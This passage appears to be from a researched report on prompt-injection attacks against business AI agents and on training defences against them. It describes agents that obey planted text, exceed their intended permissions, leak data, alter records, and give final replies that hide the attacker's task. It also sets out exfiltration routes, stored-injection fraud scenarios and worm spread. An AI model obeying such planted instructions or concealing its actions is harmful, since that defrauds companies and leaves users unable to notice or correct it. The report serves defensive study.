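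The third flaw let the outsider post messages. One of Agentforce's standard actions replied to Slack conversations without asking the employee to confirm or showing who had prompted the reply. The outsider could therefore plant a lead that made the company's own agent post a phishing message, meant to trick colleagues into giving up passwords or other access. Salesforce had announced confirmation for all standard actions a year earlier, so either that change didn't cover this action or Salesforce added the action later without confirmation.

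Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the URL filter on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. The Slack flaws took longer to fix, although Poireault writes that the URL filter fix remediated the issues. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now identified who was behind them, and on 21 September that posting required an employee's approval.

### The same form a year later

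The three attacks on Agentforce differ mainly in how the data left.

| | ForcedLeak (September 2025) | PipeLeak (April 2026) | SalesBleed (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text entered | Public lead form | Public lead form | Public lead form |
| What the agent disclosed | Email addresses of other leads | Lead data | Company names, deal sizes and email addresses |
| How the data left | Image on an expired but approved domain | Email | Image address that evaded the filter; Slack link preview |
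| What Salesforce changed | Recovered the domain; enforced Trusted URLs | Confirmation for email actions by default | Repaired the filter; confirmation and attribution in Slack |

Salesforce could hardly close the form, since it exists so that strangers can write to the sales team. Telling an enquiry from an instruction would be as hard for a filter on the form as it was for the model. Salesforce instead controlled where data could be sent, which ordinary software can do by checking each address against a list.

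Those fixes had some effect. Nobody can repeat ForcedLeak with the old domain, and Zenity had to find errors in a URL filter that did not exist when Noma did its work. The filter flaw in SalesBleed can fairly be described as a plain software bug in a sound defence, which Salesforce has now repaired. That description fits the Slack preview less well, because a separate product fetched the link. It does not fit the phishing message at all, because the harm came from what the agent posted inside the company and nothing had to leave it.

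After a year of fixes, the agent still followed instructions in a lead at least some of the time. How often is unknown, since a demonstration only has to work once. Models may have become more resistant to injection between the two reports, but neither report would show this. Still, an attacker can submit many leads for free, so even a low success rate would make the attack usable.

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed would both have exposed less if the agent had been able to open only the lead it was working on. Limiting the agent's permissions this way reduces the loss however an attacker gets the data out. According to Poireault, Zenity's diagnosis covers any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. Such an agent "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place", and a company can remove any one of them.

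Microsoft's products have a similar history. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, about eighteen months after EchoLeak, describes three new ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click, all starting from email. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells security for AI agents. Two vendors with large security teams have now each had a recurrence, which suggests that the problem is not specific to Salesforce. The head of Aim Labs predicted this in 2025, when he described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak and called such flaws "endemic" to agents that retrieve outside text.

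### Demonstrations and crimes

Researchers carried out every attack described so far, and the vendors had a chance to fix the flaws before most of the details came out. 三村 found no sign in public material that criminals had used SalesBleed. News coverage doesn't always make clear that the attacks were research. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) appeared under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although ReLeak was Cato's own research. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the Capsule findings as a direct harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice". Security Boulevard more carefully describes flaws that "could have allowed" outsiders to leak data. Counts of data theft based on such databases will therefore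 include some laboratory tests.

Criminals stole a great deal of CRM data over the same period by other means. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that used methods associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing and selling data. The intruders tricked employees over the phone and abused OAuth, a standard that lets users give one application access to their account with another. The connected application holds a token that works without a password, so anyone who obtains the token can read what the application could read.

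Companies that connect their software to many customers' CRMs are attractive targets. In August 2025 Salesforce cut off Drift, an application from Salesloft, after a security incident. In June 2026 an intruder reached Salesforce data belonging to customers of Klue, a market intelligence service, as Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*. Those customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

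None of these thefts required prompt injection. A thief with a stolen token can export records directly, whenever he chooses, while one who plants a lead containing malicious instructions has to wait for an employee to ask about it, hope that the model complies, and find an exfiltration route that the vendor has not closed. This probably largely explains why, despite the number of published injection attacks on CRM agents, no criminal ones have been publicly confirmed. Confirmed criminal cases could therefore appear if companies get better at protecting tokens or connect many more agents to their records.

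The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an injection leaves few traces. The CRM's log would show an authorised agent running a query during working hours, with no failed login or unfamiliar device. In SalesBleed, the only visible warning was a notice that the content had been stopped. Noma advised Agentforce customers to search their existing leads for odd instructions. A company that never did this would be unlikely to discover an attempted attack.

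Outside CRM systems, criminals have begun to plant injections. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). These pages are good evidence of intent but poor evidence of losses, because the hidden text earns nothing unless an agent visits the page, can make payments and obeys. The method also carries over easily to business software, since putting the same kind of text into a support form is no harder than putting it on a web page.

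### Stolen data and altered data

Most of the disclosed attacks on business agents copied data, and few altered any. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes one exception, an attack by Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury on Einstein, an earlier Salesforce assistant. Bargury planted harmless-looking records in the CRM and waited for a sales representative to ask a routine question. The planted text then made the assistant update contact details so that the company's communication with its customers went through domains he controlled. Researchers have also got ServiceNow's agents to change records. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how a travel-booking agent built in Copilot Studio was made to book a trip for $0.

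PipeLeak, ShareLeak and Zenity's attack on the McKinsey replica all depended on a write tool, because they leaked data by email and sending email counts as write access. ForcedLeak and the image version of SalesBleed needed no write tool, so an agent without write access can still leak data if the software around it displays images.

Part of the imbalance is probably because data theft is easier to demonstrate. A stolen email address in the researcher's own server log is simple, convincing proof, and collecting it doesn't change the test system. To show that an agent could corrupt a ledger, someone first has to build a realistic billing process. In its report, for example, Noma warns that attackers could "manipulate CRM records", but its demonstration only read them.

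Commercial motives may matter too. The companies behind these findings sell protection for AI agents, and Noma's report ends with an invitation to contact the company about it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's McKinsey replica "sobering reading", but also expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response to the findings, so that suspicion is a reason to doubt the forecasts of damage more than the attacks. Commercial motives could also explain a preference for demonstrating data theft, which customers and journalists already understand from ordinary breaches.

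Altering records may also in fact be harder than reading them on some products. Companies often give an agent one broad tool for searching records and several narrow ones for changing them. Salesforce has required confirmation for a growing list of write actions since August 2025, while searches run without it. An attacker trying to cancel an order through Agentforce may therefore need an employee to confirm the action, which gives the employee a chance to notice the attack.

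Where no such check exists, though, altering data is simpler than stealing it, because the attacker doesn't have to send anything out of the system. Noma and Zenity both spent much of their effort on that step. Noma had to find an expired domain, and Zenity had to find a fault in a filter. An attacker who wants the refund agent to credit his own invoice, or to replace a reseller's bank details with his own, needs only the entry point and the agent's permissions. The billing system makes the change internally and the money arrives by the normal payment route, so a control like Trusted URLs would have nothing to block.

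## What write access adds: fraud, corrupted records and spread between agents

A false refund is an unauthorised change, which security engineers class as a breach of integrity rather than of confidentiality, the category for leaks. The controls on outgoing data that vendors added after the CRM attacks do not prevent false refunds.

However, a bad write does less harm than a leak in one respect, because a company can change a record back but cannot retrieve a stolen customer list from everyone who has copied it. The harm from a bad write therefore depends on how soon somebody notices it and what it causes before then.

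### What the company can undo

Suppose the attacker opens a small subscription under a false name and sends the refund agent several tickets on 12 June. The amounts and deadlines below are assumptions, since real ones depend on the company's contracts, banks and software.

| What the agent does on 12 June | How long the company can easily undo it | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the attacker $400 when the company owed him $40 | Until he spends the credit or cashes it out, say 14 days | The company has to pursue a customer who gave a false name |
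| Replaces a reseller's bank details with the attacker's | Until the next commission run on 1 July, 19 days | $30,000 goes to the attacker, and the company can only ask the banks to return it |
| Adds a note that billing has approved another refund | Until a person or an agent relies on the note | Staff have to find and review every decision based on it |
| Emails a customer false payment instructions | Not at all | The company can only send a correction |

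The false credit costs the company at most $360, but the changed bank details cost it more with every commission run until somebody notices. The call that changes them contains no amount, so a cap on credits would not apply to it. Ordinary payment software sends the $30,000 weeks after the agent has finished. The company still owes the reseller, so unless the banks recover the first payment, it pays $60,000 to settle a $30,000 debt. The reseller would probably complain within days. But if the attacker gets the agent to restore the old details on 2 July, staff who check the record will see the right account number, and only the change history will show the fraud.

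False notes and altered contact details can take longer to discover because no money is missing. If the agent edits 300 records a day and the company discovers the problem after ten days, staff have 3,000 edits to check, all under the same account name. Restoring a backup from before the attack would also erase ten days of correct edits. To tell good edits from bad ones, the company needs a log of what the agent had read before each edit.

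### Changed prices and cancelled orders

A Tenable test that produced a $0 trip shows how a builder can grant an agent more write access than intended. In December 2025, Tenable built a mock travel agent in Copilot Studio and gave it invented customers and card numbers. Customers could use the agent to book trips and to summarize or edit bookings. The researchers typed their attacks directly to the agent. It at first refused to list its tools, but gave the full list in response to a variant of a known injection.

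The researchers then asked for bookings 23 to 25. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one record at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking. The agent called the tool three times and disclosed all three customers' card details, because no software checked whose bookings they were. To get the free trip, the researchers asked the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0. Customers needed the editing tool to change dates and guest numbers, but its permissions also covered the price field, so only the agent's written instructions protected the price. Tenable wrote both the agent and the attack, so the test is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

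A test on a working business, though a very small one, provides stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on a vending machine in the company's office, which an AI agent from the firm Andon Labs manages. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It first practised on a simulated copy of the agent, where it could watch the tool calls, and then used what had worked on the live one. It achieved all three of its goals:

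- It cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed.
- It had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The minimum price did little to limit the loss on a $100 item. Achieving the second goal also made the company spend money on new stock, and resetting the price would not recover that money. GPT-Red had advantages that the refund attacker lacks, including a description of the system and a close replica to practise on. An outsider could get a similar replica by buying the same commercial product, if the vendor sells it to anyone. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and said in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

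### Money lost through injected agents

In the clearest confirmed theft, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens in May 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The wallet service Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and its agent, Bankrbot, obeyed commands from Grok's X account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools. He then sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order to transfer the tokens. He did not need the wallet's private key, according to the headline of CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

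BeInCrypto values the tokens at roughly $150,000, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts them at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest remained in dispute. Because no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, the recovery depended on what people did afterwards.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone posing as an administrator extracted $47,000 from a wallet controlled by an agent called Freysa. That case is weaker evidence of crime because Freysa was a public game that invited players to try to win the money. Neither loss involved a company's billing system.

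Current models rarely pay a recipient their instructions forbid. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks that people had written against a simulated bank's payment agent to win prizes. With no other check in place, 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 attempts, or 0.18%. The attackers did not adapt their messages to these models, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Two of the 790 attack sessions produced half of the forbidden payments, so the average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can achieve.

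This count would miss a false refund, because the refund policy allows payments to customers and the fraudster is a customer. In one of Uchibeke's set-ups, which had a single approved recipient, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of attempts. Almost all of that money went to the approved recipient, and the benchmark does not measure whether the payments were legitimate.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to the refund case, because most of the scams it recorded were repeat charges or prices above the list price. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, but GPT-6 Luna passed only two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. A company that switches its refund agent to another model from the same developer could therefore become much more vulnerable to fraud.

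Even a strong model can fall for an attack. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 operated a cryptocurrency wallet and resisted five of six injections. The other, hidden in technical documentation, led it to propose a deposit to a fake service. The researchers ran each task only once with this model. They also told it that it was using a test network, which may have made it more careful than it would be in real use.

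### Text that one agent stores and another trusts

An agent with write access can pass an attack on to other agents. Suppose an attacker's ticket gets the refund agent to add a note to a reseller's record, with new bank details and a statement that finance has approved them. The CRM lists the refund agent as the note's author. A week later, a second agent that prepares commission payments reads the record. Its developers told it to distrust tickets and emails but to rely on internal notes, so it pays the new account.

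This is a stored, or second-order, injection, in which planted text sits in a record until another program reads it. The note crossed a trust boundary, a point where data enters a more trusted part of a system and should be checked. The second agent saw who had saved the text but not who had written it. Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it accepted an order because the order came from Grok's account.

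A payment can carry planted text into a company's records. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41, on the assistant in the digital bank Bunq's app. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a phishing message in the app. The refund agent's billing records could likewise contain planted instructions in any field that customers can fill in.

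In November 2025 the security company AppOmni disclosed a case in which one ServiceNow agent recruited another that had more powerful tools. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other users' tickets. This user's ticket contained an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the user's own, and to find another agent if the first agent could not do it.

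An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to process the new one. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so ServiceNow's software passed the job to a record-management agent that could also edit them. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where he could read it. Both agents ran with the administrator's privileges. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

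The attack leaked data without sending anything outside ServiceNow. Writing data into a record that the attacker can open leaks it just as an image link or an email would, but a filter on outgoing addresses would not have caught this attack. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which would have let that user act without further injection.

Several settings combined to make the attack possible.

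| Setting | Default at the time | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model supports agent discovery | Yes, for both models on offer | Agents could find others to take over a task |
| Agents in the same channel form one team | Yes | The two agents could work together |
| A published agent is discoverable | Yes | The software could select the editing agent |
| Agents use the privileges of whoever starts the task | Yes | The attack gained an administrator's access |
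| A tool runs without supervision | Set for each tool | No person had to approve the edit |

AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, recommends requiring supervision for tools that edit records or send email, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that the AI had no bug, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". That makes the finding more worrying for customers, because no patch will remove the behaviour and each administrator has to notice the settings.

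### Memory and self-copying attacks

Brodt and colleagues argue that such attacks, which they call "promptware", now resemble malware. They divide an attack into seven stages: getting text into the model's input, overcoming the model's restrictions, exploring the system, persisting, receiving new orders, spreading, and doing the intended harm. An attacker can skip stages; a false refund needs only the first and the last, because the agent already issues refunds.

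Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text sits in a document, email or record, such as a note on one reseller's record, and affects the agent only when the agent fetches it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which the harness adds to every session. If the refund agent kept a file of lessons from past tickets, one false lesson about who may approve refunds could affect every later customer. Brodt and colleagues write that this second kind "guarantees" reactivation, but it guarantees only that the model will read the text again, and the model may still ignore it.

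Researchers first demonstrated memory attacks on ChatGPT. In September 2024, a web page planted instructions in its memory that leaked data from later conversations. A month later, another demonstration used the memory to make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from pages the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the attack without planting it again. The refund agent's attacker would not need such pages, because he can send new instructions as tickets. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers were still finding ways to poison memory in July 2026, when memory poisoning featured in one of four agent attacks published within ten days.

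Write access also lets an attack copy itself. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants. A malicious email made an assistant include the same instructions in its outgoing messages, where other assistants could retrieve them. Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects:

$$R = m \times a \times p,$$

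where $m$ is the number of infected messages it sends before someone stops it, $a$ is the share that reach another agent able to send messages, and $p$ is the chance that this agent obeys. Suppose that each infected agent sends 50 messages and 10% reach such an agent. If 5% of those agents obey, $R$ is 0.25 and the worm dies out. If 30% obey, $R$ is 1.5 and it grows. More resistant models can therefore stop a worm while still leaving a company open to single frauds, since one success out of many tickets is enough to change a bank account.

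Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies and found spreading in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Twelve of those 21 involved persistence. The researchers picked prominent cases, and most were demonstrations, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what criminals are doing. "Spreading" also covers cases in which one agent triggers another application on the same device. None of the 36 attacks included all seven stages.

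### What the final reply leaves out

A person who reads the agent's final reply might catch an unauthorised change in time to undo it, but only if the reply mentions the change. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often it does. They used 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task in AgentDojo, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work, and tested four models. The attack success rate splits into two parts:

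$$\text{success rate} = \text{covert rate} + \text{overt rate}.$$

A successful attack is covert if the agent's final reply gives no sign that it carried out the attacker's task, and overt if the reply reveals it. GPT-4o classified the replies. As a check, two people and a second model also labelled 500 successful attacks. The people labelled 201 as covert and GPT-4o labelled 198, so GPT-4o did not inflate the covert count.

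Among 2,087 successes by existing attacks, the order of the agent's steps was closely related to whether its reply revealed the attack (overt) or not (covert). In 70.9% of overt cases, the agent carried out the attacker's task last and then replied. In 67.7% of covert cases, it went back to the user's task before replying. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a final reply tends to summarise the agent's most recent work. They then designed an attack that presents the planted instruction as a follow-up from the user, then steers the agent back to the original task.

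The new attack had the highest covert rate on every model. The table compares its results with no defence and with Task Shield, which blocks tool calls unrelated to the user's request. The covert shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Success, no defence | Covert share | Success, Task Shield | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 65% | 11.2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 73% | 5.2% | 80% |
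| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 47% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 80% | 20.2% | 89% |

Task Shield stopped most attacks, but users would have had more trouble noticing those that got through. This may be because a tool call that passes a relevance check also fits more naturally into the user's task, though the study did not test this.

All four models are well behind the current frontier, so the success rates are weak evidence about new systems. The link between the order of steps and the final reply may still hold for newer models, because it does not depend on a model being easy to fool. Replies revealed the attack more often in the banking tasks than overall, probably because a payment produces a confirmation that the model then repeats. The attack also disrupted users' tasks. Qwen3-235B completed 89.7% of them correctly without an attack and 35.1% under this one, and some users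 would notice the wrong answer even if the reply never mentioned a transfer.

A truthful reply from the refund agent may not help either. The agent works at night with no employee in the conversation, and its final email goes to whoever wrote the ticket. If the agent reports that it has credited $400, only the attacker reads the message.

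## Training a model to rank its instructions

By the time anyone reads the refund agent's reply, the agent has already issued any bad credit, so it would be better if the model never made the tool call. Developers try to prevent such calls by training the model on many conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source.

### The 2024 proposal

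In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and other OpenAI researchers (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed giving text different levels of privilege, as real operating systems do with programs. System messages would rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

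A model needs to follow some lower-ranking instructions to be useful. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user tells it to. Wallace and colleagues therefore called a lower-ranking instruction "aligned" if it is consistent with the goals and rules of those above it, and "misaligned" if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them, as when someone asks the car-sales bot about fluid dynamics. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

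The two kinds needed different training data. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them into parts ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines"). The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

For misaligned instructions, the researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. In tasks such as summarising a text, they counted every instruction inside the text as misaligned. They generated answers with an extra system message telling the model to treat such instructions as data, and threw out the cases where the injection still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with the extra message removed, so that it learned to behave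 as if the message were always there.

Wallace and colleagues produced indirect injections by training a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarding it when it misled the target model. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned. A refund agent trained this way should ignore a planted instruction to change bank details, but it might also ignore a customer's refund request, since both arrive as tool output. The researchers identified this as something to refine in later work.

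"The Instruction Hierarchy" tested its training method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing the result with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. It rose by up to 34% against attacks that the training data left out, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Training also worked much better than a system message that spelled out the ranking. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as often as before, except on two sets of prompts designed to trigger needless refusals.

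The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete, and most of the attacks came from fixed collections. The results still matter as early evidence that a model can learn to rank its instructions and apply that ranking to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

### The rule in formal terms

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule as an operation on sets. Number the roles from 1 at the top. Write $P_0$ for everything the model could possibly say or do, $A_i$ for the responses that would satisfy role $i$, and $P_i$ for what is still permitted once the model has considered that role. Then

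$$P_i = P_{i-1} \cap A_i, \quad \text{unless that set is empty, in which case } P_i = P_{i-1}.$$

The model starts with every possible response and keeps only those the system message allows. It then narrows the set in the same way for the developer, the user and the tool output in turn, skipping any role whose instructions would rule out all the remaining responses.

Suppose the refund agent's system message contains a hard limit on bank details, and the agent opens the ticket with the planted instruction. (A company that runs an open model can write the system message itself. With OpenAI's models, it would put the limit in the developer message.)

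| Role | Instruction | Effect on the set of responses |
|---|---|---|
| System | Never change bank details because of a ticket | Removes every response that makes such a change |
| Developer | Refund only duplicate charges on the sender's own invoices | Removes every other credit |
| User | Handle ticket 4417 | Removes responses that leave the ticket unresolved |
| Tool | Replace the reseller's bank details | None, because no remaining response does this |

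The remaining responses credit the customer for her second March payment and answer her. Each step can only remove responses from the set, so the author of a ticket cannot restore one that the company has ruled out.

An attacker can still narrow the set of responses that higher-ranking messages allow. Suppose he writes a ticket instructing the agent to copy its reply to an outside address, and no higher-ranking message mentions copies. Some of the allowed responses include a copy, so there is no conflict, and the rule, read literally, requires the model to send one. Wallace and colleagues would have classed this instruction as misaligned because it has nothing to do with the task, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority by default. The rule settles conflicts but does not include that default, so a company relying on the rule alone would have to forbid in advance everything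 harmful that an attacker might request in a ticket.

The formula also treats all of a role's instructions as a single set. If a ticket contains a fair refund request and the bank change, no permitted response satisfies both, so the model ignores both. The customer still gets her refund in this example because the user message told the agent to handle the ticket.

### Training on simple conflicts

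A model has to learn to apply this rule from examples, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways the training can go wrong. The model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, which teaches it nothing about how to rank them. If another model judges the answers, the judge's mistakes become part of the training. The model can also score well by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a set of reinforcement learning tasks, to avoid all three problems.

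The researchers first had a language model write the fixed part of each task, which consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing only valid JSON, a standard data format. The program grades the response only against the high-ranking instruction, so it works whatever text later fills the slot. They tested each program on sample responses that should pass or fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

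During training, an attacker model with its safety guardrails removed fills the slot. It reads the high-ranking instruction, writes a message meant to make the defender violate that instruction, and tries it on the current version of the defender. The grading program reports whether the attack worked, and the attacker revises its message until it stops or runs out of attempts.

The defender then answers the attacker's final message several times. The program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving.

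One group of tasks penalises needless refusals by having the attacker rewrite a harmless request to look forbidden. For example, the high-ranking message may give the model a password and state that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have picked the model that needlessly refuses more often.

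The researchers applied the full training to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. The first seven rows of the table show the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack or followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| People who revised their attacks after each attempt | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
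| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers that beat those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| Score meant to reflect users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second row is the most informative for a company facing a determined attacker. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered a shared bounty, usually $510, for breaking each combination of model and task type. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, yet succeeded less often against the trained model. They still broke it on more than one task in nine. The perfect score on OpenAI's own injections is weaker evidence because those attacks were fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained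 an attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker succeeded more often as its training went on.

The model improved on an encouraging range of tests, since tasks about kiwis and JSON have little in common with instructions planted in an agent's tool output. Its scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, so the decline appeared mainly in the quality and style of its chat answers.

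Someone who writes tickets controls neither the system message nor the developer message, so the lack of progress on conflicts between the two would not help them. It could help if the harness mislabels their text as a developer message. He et al. call correct labelling a security requirement because developers train models to give more influence to text under a privileged marker. They add that ordinary training has the same effect, because conversation logs mostly show models obeying system messages, and a model trained on those logs learns to trust that role even if nobody set out to teach it a hierarchy.

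### Training attackers and defenders together

Guo and colleagues trained a defender against a fixed attacker and, separately, trained an attacker against a fixed defender. They suggested training both at once, but warned that the two models' training objectives might drift away from actual robustness without rewards that a program can check. Four months later, in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-Red, the model that attacked the office vending machine, alongside a varied group of defenders.

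Each training scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they gain nothing by stopping work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. The Hacker News (2026) lists sample attacks that include fraudulent payment instructions and attempts to steal credentials and disable two-factor authentication.

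By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also did well in scenarios it had not trained on. In a replica of an earlier public contest, it found a working indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 Sol, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced as the company's new flagship. Sol was therefore not among the defenders trained alongside GPT-Red. OpenAI had also trained each of its major models since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

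On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol 0.05% of the time. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that contain a fake chain of thought, much like the fake reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and on Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports more than 97% accuracy on several benchmarks of indirect injections in browsing and developer tools, with no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

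The 0.05% figure is of little use for judging the refund agent because it covers direct injections, and an injection in a ticket is indirect. OpenAI also measured it using GPT-Red, the attacker that had produced Sol's training data, though in scenarios held out from training. Other people or models may find attacks that GPT-Red never tried. The fall in the success rate of fake chain-of-thought attacks is better evidence of progress because that specific technique once worked almost every time, but OpenAI's bound still allows a success rate of several percent.

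### Reserved markers and preference pairs

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it in a similar way, and most published alternatives to OpenAI's method use such open models. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separated text into two ranks, instructions and data, shortly before Wallace and colleagues proposed using several ranks. StruQ changes both the software that assembles the input and the model that processes it.

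The software marks the two parts with tokens reserved for this purpose. It also deletes any text in the data that spells out one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until none remain, because deleting one can join the text on either side into another.

The researchers then trained the model on examples, half of which contained no attack. A quarter had an extra instruction added to the data, and a quarter had a fake answer followed by a new instruction, as if the first task were already finished. The correct response always answered the genuine instruction and ignored any planted one.

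In tests on two models with about seven billion parameters each, StruQ cut the success rate of an attack that combined a fake answer with exact copies of the normal markers from 96% to zero. For attacks using slightly altered markers, which the filter would miss, the rate fell from as much as 96% to 1%. The researchers credit the reserved tokens, which give the model a signal that ordinary text cannot reproduce. The quality of the models' answers hardly changed.

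StruQ did worse against attacks tailored by computer to each example. One such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to repeatedly adjust a string of characters, making the planted instruction more likely to work. It still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other, down from 97% and 99%. Running GCG directly requires the model's weights, so a refund fraudster is unlikely to use it against a closed model.

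Whereas StruQ trains on correct responses alone, *SecAlign* (2024) pairs each one with an incorrect response. Given an input $x$ with a planted instruction, the preferred response $y_w$ answers the genuine instruction and the rejected response $y_l$ answers the planted one. No person has to label these pairs, because a program can build the attacked inputs by joining existing examples. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

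$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} .$$

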